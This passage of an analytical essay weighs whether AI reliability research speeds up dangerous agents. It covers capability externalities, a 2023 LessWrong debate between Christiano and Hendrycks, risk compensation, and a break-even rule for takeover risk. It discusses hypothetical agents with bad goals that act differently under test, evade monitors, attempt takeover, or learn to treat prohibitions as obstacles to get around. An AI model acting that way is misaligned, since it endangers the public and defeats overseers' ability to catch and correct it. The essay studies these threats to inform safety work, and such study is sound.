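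The definition of failure is the hardest part to carry over to AI agents. An aircraft's designers can state what an altitude sensor should report and how far it may be wrong. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an agent that will run a company for five years, because the owners want it to think of things they haven't. Developers might instead specify only what the agent must never do. This works for rules a program can check, such as "never change the live database". It works much less well for "never mislead a customer" or "never seek power", because people disagree about what counts and no one knows how to verify such rules across every situation an agent might meet.

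The other difficulty is testing agents under real operating conditions, because developers can't safely give an agent a real opportunity to take power to see what it does. Its behavior in safe tests would be a good guide only if developers understood the reasons for that behavior well enough to predict what the agent would do in new situations. Engineers often understand aircraft parts that well, but researchers don't yet have that understanding of AI models' aims.

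The methods carry over much better to the barriers around an agent, and strengthening those barriers doesn't make the agent better at planning. "This machine may connect only to the following addresses" is an exact specification, and engineers can test it, add a second barrier in case the first fails, and set an alarm for anything that gets through. In the cases Anthropic found in its transcripts, models had reached real systems because of a configuration error, which is an ordinary engineering failure. Pan and colleagues recommend several controls for such tests, including blocking all network access except to approved targets and having a switch that shuts the agent down.

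Reporting incidents, as aviation does, would also be useful if the reports included how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode. The four companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's apparent improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once the analysis accounted for how unevenly the events were spread over time. If an agent company publishes its accidents without the number of tasks performed, outsiders can't tell whether its agents are getting safer.

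On balance, reliable agents are easier to oversee when their failures are accidental. Consistency makes those failures easier to reproduce, and good confidence estimates help people find them. For an agent that may be hiding something, consistency is useful only in tests the agent can't distinguish from real work, and its stated confidence is useful only alongside random checks. Fewer accidents should help with overseeing both kinds of agent, but only if companies use the time saved to examine the remaining incidents instead of cutting reviewers. Recoverability and governability are the safest properties to improve, because they limit the harm from both kinds of agent as long as the agent can't tamper with the controls.

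## Whether safety research on reliability brings dangerous agents sooner

According to premise 5, reliability work done for safety changes when dangerous agents arrive by enough to matter. A safety project's effect on timing is the difference between when dangerous agents arrive with the project and when they would have arrived without it.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is an increase in general AI capability that results from research meant to improve safety. The name comes from economics, where an externality is an effect of a transaction on people outside it, such as the factory smoke that neighbours breathe.

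Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warn in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire. They want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, an approach often called differential progress. The reasoning is that developers will make AI more capable anyway, so safety researchers should try to have safety further advanced by then.

The paper borrows an equation from engineers who study industrial risk:

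risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that hazard, exposure and vulnerability interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by being far from people's homes, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. For an agent, blocking its access to a live database reduces exposure, and keeping a backup reduces vulnerability. Training the agent to make fewer mistakes reduces the hazard of accidents, but if the agent has a bad goal, the same training makes that goal more hazardous.

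Hendrycks and Mazeika also want researchers to keep adding nines of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example), however many a system already has. If a system could destroy civilization, each extra nine makes that ten times less likely, and on simple assumptions civilization lasts ten times as long. This reasoning holds when success means avoiding a catastrophe, but an extra nine of reliability at completing each step of a plan lengthens the harmful plans an agent can carry out as much as the useful ones.

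We can't tell which case applies from the labels researchers give their work. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and define robustness as the ability to withstand adversaries, unusual situations and rare shocks. An agent that keeps working through outages and changed file formats is more robust in this sense, but also better at long jobs in general.

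### A debate on LessWrong in 2023

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that people wrongly treat capabilities and alignment as separate directions, when "they're almost the same thing". Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, argued about the remark under the post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*.

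The first long reply appears to be by Paul Christiano, since another participant mentions the writer's early work on training models with human feedback. Christiano rejected part of Altman's view. He granted that smarter AI may understand better that people don't want it to harm them, but argued that reaching smarter AI sooner doesn't reduce the danger, because weak AI was never going to kill anyone. In his view, the important thing is how safe AI is once it has a given level of capability.

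But Christiano thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that makes AI more useful, because researchers would give up realistic ways of making AI safe and delay its adoption only slightly. He would rather have ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress than one unit of safety progress with no capability progress.

Hendrycks disagreed in comments collected in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. He pointed to topics that improve safety with little effect on general capability, such as finding hidden behaviors planted in a model, detecting anomalies, and defending models against inputs designed to fool them. He accepted that the real aim is a better ratio of safety to capability, but he didn't trust researchers to judge that ratio case by case when competition and motivated reasoning push them toward stronger models. He thought a rule of minimizing side effects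 on capability was safer.

His main example was InstructGPT, a project in which OpenAI's alignment team trained models to follow instructions. Hendrycks believed it made ChatGPT arrive far earlier and so drew billions of dollars into AI. Christiano blamed OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to anyone, and noted that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without attracting attention.

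They came closest to this question when Christiano argued that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any robustness work that succeeds in practice will make AI products more valuable. Dan H answered, "I do not equate general capabilities with making something more valuable." By general capabilities he meant broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning. In image recognition, he would measure them by accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, because that accuracy predicts performance on many other tasks. Defending an image model against adversarial inputs lowers its ImageNet accuracy and so makes it less capable in this sense, but a company might still pay for the defence.

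Hendrycks divided truthfulness in a similar way. An AI that asserts only true things needs accurate beliefs, confidence that matches its accuracy, and honesty about what it believes. He called accurate beliefs a capability goal and the other two safety goals.

Hendrycks's distinction is useful for some kinds of reliability. A calibrated agent may be no better at its job than an overconfident one, though a customer would pay more for it. But his list of general capabilities includes planning, executing clear instructions and making sequential decisions, which developers improve when they train an agent to finish long tasks. That training has a capability externality even by his narrower definition.

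### How large the effect might be

Christiano roughly estimated that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed up progress by perhaps only 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would have a smaller effect because they aren't trying to speed up progress.

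At 1%, a year of work by all safety researchers together would bring later developments forward by less than four days, and even at 3%, by only 11 days. Christiano called this an a priori argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

Another participant objected that people worried about AI safety have unusually valuable ideas, citing Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano replied that the field has plenty of clever ideas but has consistently underrated simply training larger models. He thought safety-minded people had accelerated AI mainly by correcting that mistake, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But they did that deliberately, expecting a large advance in capabilities, so the acceleration wasn't a side effect of safety research.

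The essay *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues against this way of thinking. It says that others might not have made a discovery soon, even if it looks obvious in hindsight, and that small contributions to capabilities add up if every safety researcher dismisses their own. It also argues that progress compounds, so a small step now could make a catastrophe happen much sooner.

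Commenters pointed out that the compounding argument fails for the exponential growth the essay describes. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and a project raises it once by 1%. AI then reaches any later level about five days early, whether that level was three years away or thirty. The supposedly small increase in the essay's graph was actually a doubling.

Compounding does matter if better AI raises the growth rate, as it might when agents do much of the research on their successors. If the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 1% gain in capability shortens the time until runaway growth by about 1%. That is 11 days if runaway growth is three years away, and more than three months if it is thirty years away. One commenter suggested this kind of growth was possible but was unsure whether it describes AI.

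A different commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* broke the cost of externalities into three factors:

cost of externalities / value of safety work ≈ A × B × C

A is the share of AI researchers who work on safety, which the commenter put at 1% to 10%. B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, as a fraction of how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly, which the commenter guessed was 10%. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which the commenter guessed was 10. Multiplying the three gives a harm equal to 1% to 10% of the value of the safety work. After allowing for other influences on the speed of AI progress, such as better chips, the commenter settled on about 1%.

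The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about B. At 100%, the downside would be between a tenth and the full size of the benefit, and at 1,000% it would be at least as large as the benefit.

B probably varies enormously between reliability projects, and an average over all safety research hides this. Designing a better way to restrict an agent's network access contributes almost nothing to general capability. Finding a better way to train agents on month-long projects is much the same work as capabilities research, so B could be close to 100%.

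The same commenter estimated that ruling out 30% of safety topics to avoid externalities would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all safety work by 30%, because the remaining topics would become crowded.

### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Customers will pay for agents that finish the job. If unreliability keeps agents out of as many applications as Christiano supposed, the first company to fix it stands to make a lot of money. This makes any technique for fixing it more valuable, but it also makes it more likely that someone would have found the technique soon without help from safety researchers.

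A technique can directly bring dangerous agents sooner only if companies would otherwise have lacked it when building them. Suppose a safety researcher publishes a better way for agents to keep notes, and an engineer at a company would have thought of it six months later. If the first agent capable of a takeover is three years away, its developers will have the technique either way. Publishing early would then affect the date only indirectly, for instance if better products attracted more investment in the meantime.

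METR's time horizons can be used to roughly convert gains in reliability into time. The 50% horizon of the best agents has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so a technique that lengthens it by 5% equals about nine days of progress. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody else would find the technique in time, the expected acceleration is a little under two days. A technique that doubled the horizon would equal 131 days of progress, or an expected acceleration of 26 days at the same odds. Most of the possible harm therefore comes from rare breakthroughs, which companies are also looking for.

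But the Princeton group found that consistency improved little despite the money at stake, which is a reason to doubt that companies will soon fix every kind of unreliability. If each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) is about as hard as the last, as Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expected, unreliability could keep agents out of high-stakes work long after they are clever enough to do it. A shortcut to an extra nine would then bring them into that work considerably sooner.

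Progress on consistency may have been slow because companies neglected it, rewarding agents for succeeding and paying little attention to how their failures vary. Hägele and colleagues made this point about the division of error into bias and variance. If companies have neglected consistency, a few people working directly on it could make quick progress. But companies may instead have tried hard and found the problem difficult, in which case a few more people would add little.

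The first explanation seems plausible for consistency from run to run, which few benchmarks measured before 2026. It is much less plausible for the ability to finish long tasks, because companies train for that directly and the time horizons METR measures have grown quickly. A takeover depends more on finishing a long plan than on finishing it the same way every time, so companies are least likely to neglect the ability that matters most for the worry.

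The same discount applies to the benefits of safety research. If a company would have built a reliable monitor within three months anyway, a researcher who builds it now adds three months of better monitoring. Those months prevent some accidents, but they do little to prevent takeover if no agent is yet capable of it. It would be inconsistent to excuse a project's harmful side effects because companies would have done the same work, and then credit the project with its full effect on safety.

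### Measures that rise with capability

Critics call it "safetywashing" to present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks's ImageNet example suggests checking for this by testing whether a safety measure rises with general capability across models. He argued that such results should determine what counts as safety work, because researchers often guess wrong about which properties improve together.

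Among the four agents from Princeton's tracker described earlier, predictability and rule-keeping mostly rise with accuracy, but outcome consistency doesn't. Four agents picked for their extreme scores are poor evidence of a correlation, though. The parts of predictability also don't all improve together, since discrimination stalled on open-ended tasks.

A correlation also leaves the direction of cause open. Models may become better calibrated because they become more capable, in which case training an agent to be calibrated needn't make it more capable. The correlation would still suggest that calibration will improve without much targeted work. Such work is more likely to make a difference on a measure that doesn't rise with capability, such as consistency. For someone who accepts the worry, that makes consistency the best target if it means an agent gives the same correct refusal every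 time, but the worst if it means the agent dependably completes long plans that it used to complete only occasionally.

### When safer agents lead people to take more risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Similarly, people may let more reliable agents do more without supervision.

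Suppose an agent causes a serious accident once in every 10,000 unsupervised actions. A company accepts one serious accident a year, so it lets the agent take 10,000 unsupervised actions a year. The agent also does something harmful on purpose once in a million actions. Reliability work then makes accidents ten times rarer without changing the agent's goals.

| | Unsupervised actions a year | Accidents a year | Deliberate harmful acts a year |
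|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| After, with the same use | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| After, with three times the use | 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| After, with ten times the use | 100,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

If the company expands use until accidents return to their old level, the agent does ten times as much work and commits ten times as many deliberate harmful acts. The company may not notice the increase in deliberate harm, because it set its limits by the accidents it could see. Even if use only triples, deliberate harm triples while accidents fall. This doesn't require any change in how capable or coherent the agent is, so it doesn't depend on the first two premises.

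How strongly companies would respond is uncertain. Experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, which fits the model. But many people at technology companies already give agents all the access they have themselves, so they can't extend it much further.

Something similar could happen when a developer decides whether to release a model at all. Suppose the developer will release it only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1%. If safety work cuts that chance from 3% to 0.9%, the developer may then release a model it would otherwise have kept back, which would raise the danger to the public from almost nothing to 0.9%. The developer's limit may well be too high, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in setting it. However, if a rival would otherwise have released a model with a 3% risk, having the safer one on the market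 instead would be an improvement.

In response to this objection, Hendrycks accepted in the 2023 debate that people are more likely to use a model they regard as safe, so even pure safety work could bring danger forward. But he thought this effect was very small compared with that of working directly on capabilities. He added that the same argument would count against discussing the risks of AI, since this draws attention and investment to it, and that no industry gives up safety measures because they might create a false sense of security. His reply is a good reason to continue safety work, but also to pair improvements in an agent's reliability with limits on access that don't loosen automatically as accidents become rarer.

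### A break-even rule

A simple rule brings these considerations together. On takeover grounds alone, a project is worth doing if

risk removed > months brought forward × risk added per lost month

The left side is how much the project reduces the chance of a takeover, in percentage points, after subtracting any risk added by wider use. The right side is the risk added by having less time to prepare. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%, and each extra month of preparation would reduce it by a hundredth of its value, or 0.2 percentage points. A project that brings dangerous agents forward by 0.1 months, about three days, must then lower the risk by more than 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 points to be worthwhile. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

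| Months brought forward | Points of risk added per lost month | Points the project must remove | As a share of a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

If Christiano's estimate is right, the whole field's side effects add up to roughly 0.1 months a year, so most single projects belong in the first row or have an even smaller effect. A project that finds a major new way to train agents on long tasks could belong in the last two rows.

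Suppose a project makes monitors more reliable, so that a company catches 51% of seriously misaligned agents instead of 50%. If a takeover can only happen through an agent that the company fails to catch, this cuts the 20% risk by a fiftieth, or 0.4 points. If the project has only a one-in-twenty chance of making that difference, after allowing for what companies would have done anyway, its expected benefit is 0.02 points. Bringing dangerous agents forward by 0.1 months would cancel that benefit. A better monitor should bring them forward by much less, so the project looks clearly worthwhile.

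By contrast, a project that only helps agents persist through long tasks may not reduce takeover risk at all. If it doesn't, it fails the rule no matter how little acceleration it causes. Its supporters would then have to show that it also helps oversight or safety research, or justify it by its other benefits.

The risk per lost month is the hardest input to estimate, and it may be negative, meaning that losing time reduces risk. A commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* argued that progress made now partly replaces progress that would have come later. If bringing today's AI forward by a year brings dangerous AI forward by only half a year, people lose a year before today's AI arrives but gain half a year between then and the arrival of dangerous AI. Safety research is probably more productive when dangerous systems are close. The gain cancels the loss if later years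 are worth twice as much as earlier ones, and acceleration helps if they are worth three times as much. The commenter nonetheless thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful on balance.

This argument might apply fairly strongly to reliability. An agent that can complete a 12-hour task half the time but a one-hour task only 80% of the time has abilities that people can't yet depend on. If developers solved that problem suddenly, agents could move from supervised trials to important work within months. Gradual progress would give companies and governments more time with agents of intermediate strength. The essay's answer is that developers can't use up such hidden abilities without discovering new ones. For agents, this seems true of general training methods, which also improve the next model, but less true of a test suite that makes one product dependable.

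The rule leaves out the separate benefit of preventing accidents. Christiano thought that smarter AI would be less likely to crash a car, cause a nuclear meltdown or start a war by misunderstanding a strategic situation, though he considered such errors a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research. Comparing accidents with takeover requires a common measure, such as expected deaths. Suppose the persistence project above brings danger forward by 0.01 months, which adds 0.002 percentage points of risk, or one chance in 50,000. If a takeover killed all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 160,000 lives. Preventing the loss of databases would not make up for that, but reducing the chance of a war might.

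The comparison depends heavily on its inputs, and multiplying an invented probability by 8 billion makes almost any project look terrible or wonderful. The accidents, at least, are real and can be counted. Even so, someone who accepts figures of this size can't justify persistence work on the grounds that it prevents ordinary accidents, especially since companies have their own reasons to prevent those.

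### Sorting reliability work

Three questions help assess a project without precise figures. The first is whether it lets agents run unsupervised for longer, which gives them more opportunity to carry out a harmful plan. The second is whether it shapes what an agent pursues, which could make the agent's goals better or worse. The third is whether it provides a check controlled by someone other than the agent, since such a check still works if the agent's goals are bad.

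| Kind of work | Does it lengthen unsupervised runs? | Does it shape what the agent pursues? | Who holds the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission limits and rollback | Only if people respond by supervising less | No | People, through controls outside the agent |
| Calibration and deferral to people | It interrupts doubtful runs but may lengthen routine ones | Possibly, if training teaches the agent to accept correction | The agent chooses when to ask, and a person decides |
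| Outside checks | Yes, on work the check covers | Only if developers train the agent on the results | Whoever writes and runs the check |
| Voting and decomposition | Yes, on work that someone can divide | No | The program that assigns steps and counts votes |
| Persistence and retries | Yes | Simple retries don't, but training for persistence can | Mostly the agent |
| Memory and long-horizon training | Yes, on almost any work | Possibly more than any other kind | The agent during the task, and developers when they score it |

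The worry hardly applies to permission limits and rollback, because they add almost nothing to an agent's abilities. They follow what Hendrycks and Mazeika call the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires. Their main danger is risk compensation, as when a company with good backups stops checking what its agents do.

The worry applies most to memory and long-horizon training. Both improve an agent's performance on unfamiliar projects, and training on very long tasks is also the most plausible way for reliability work to produce lasting aims. These methods are commercially valuable, so an extra safety researcher may change little, but any difference they do make here is more likely to be harmful. Memory in the form of simple notes is less of a concern than training, particularly if people can read and correct the notes.

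Outside checks and voting fall in between, because they help only when someone has written a test or divided the task into steps. That would change if agents became good at writing the tests and dividing up the tasks themselves, because they could then check their own work.

Calibration is the hardest to classify. Hendrycks counts it as a safety goal, and it helps people decide what to review. But a well-calibrated agent would also hold back from a takeover attempt that was likely to fail, and that failure could have warned people. Training an agent to stop and ask seems safer than training it only to estimate its chances of success, though an agent with bad goals could still choose not to ask.

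The risk from persistence also depends on how developers achieve it. A few lines of code that resend a request after a timeout, and stop if the server refuses permission, don't change the agent's dispositions. Training that rewards an agent for getting past every obstacle may teach it to treat prohibitions as errors to get around. A product announcement would describe either change as better reliability.

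Even safety research that seems to have no effect on capabilities can turn out to have one. Dan H wrote that transparency research, which tries to reveal how models work internally, had produced "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Another participant replied by pointing to Hyena Hierarchy, a design for models that might handle much longer texts. The Hyena Hierarchy paper cites a good deal of transparency research, though the citations don't show that this research made the design possible. If the design worked as promised, it would help agents remember more of a long task, which the transparency researchers were not trying to do.
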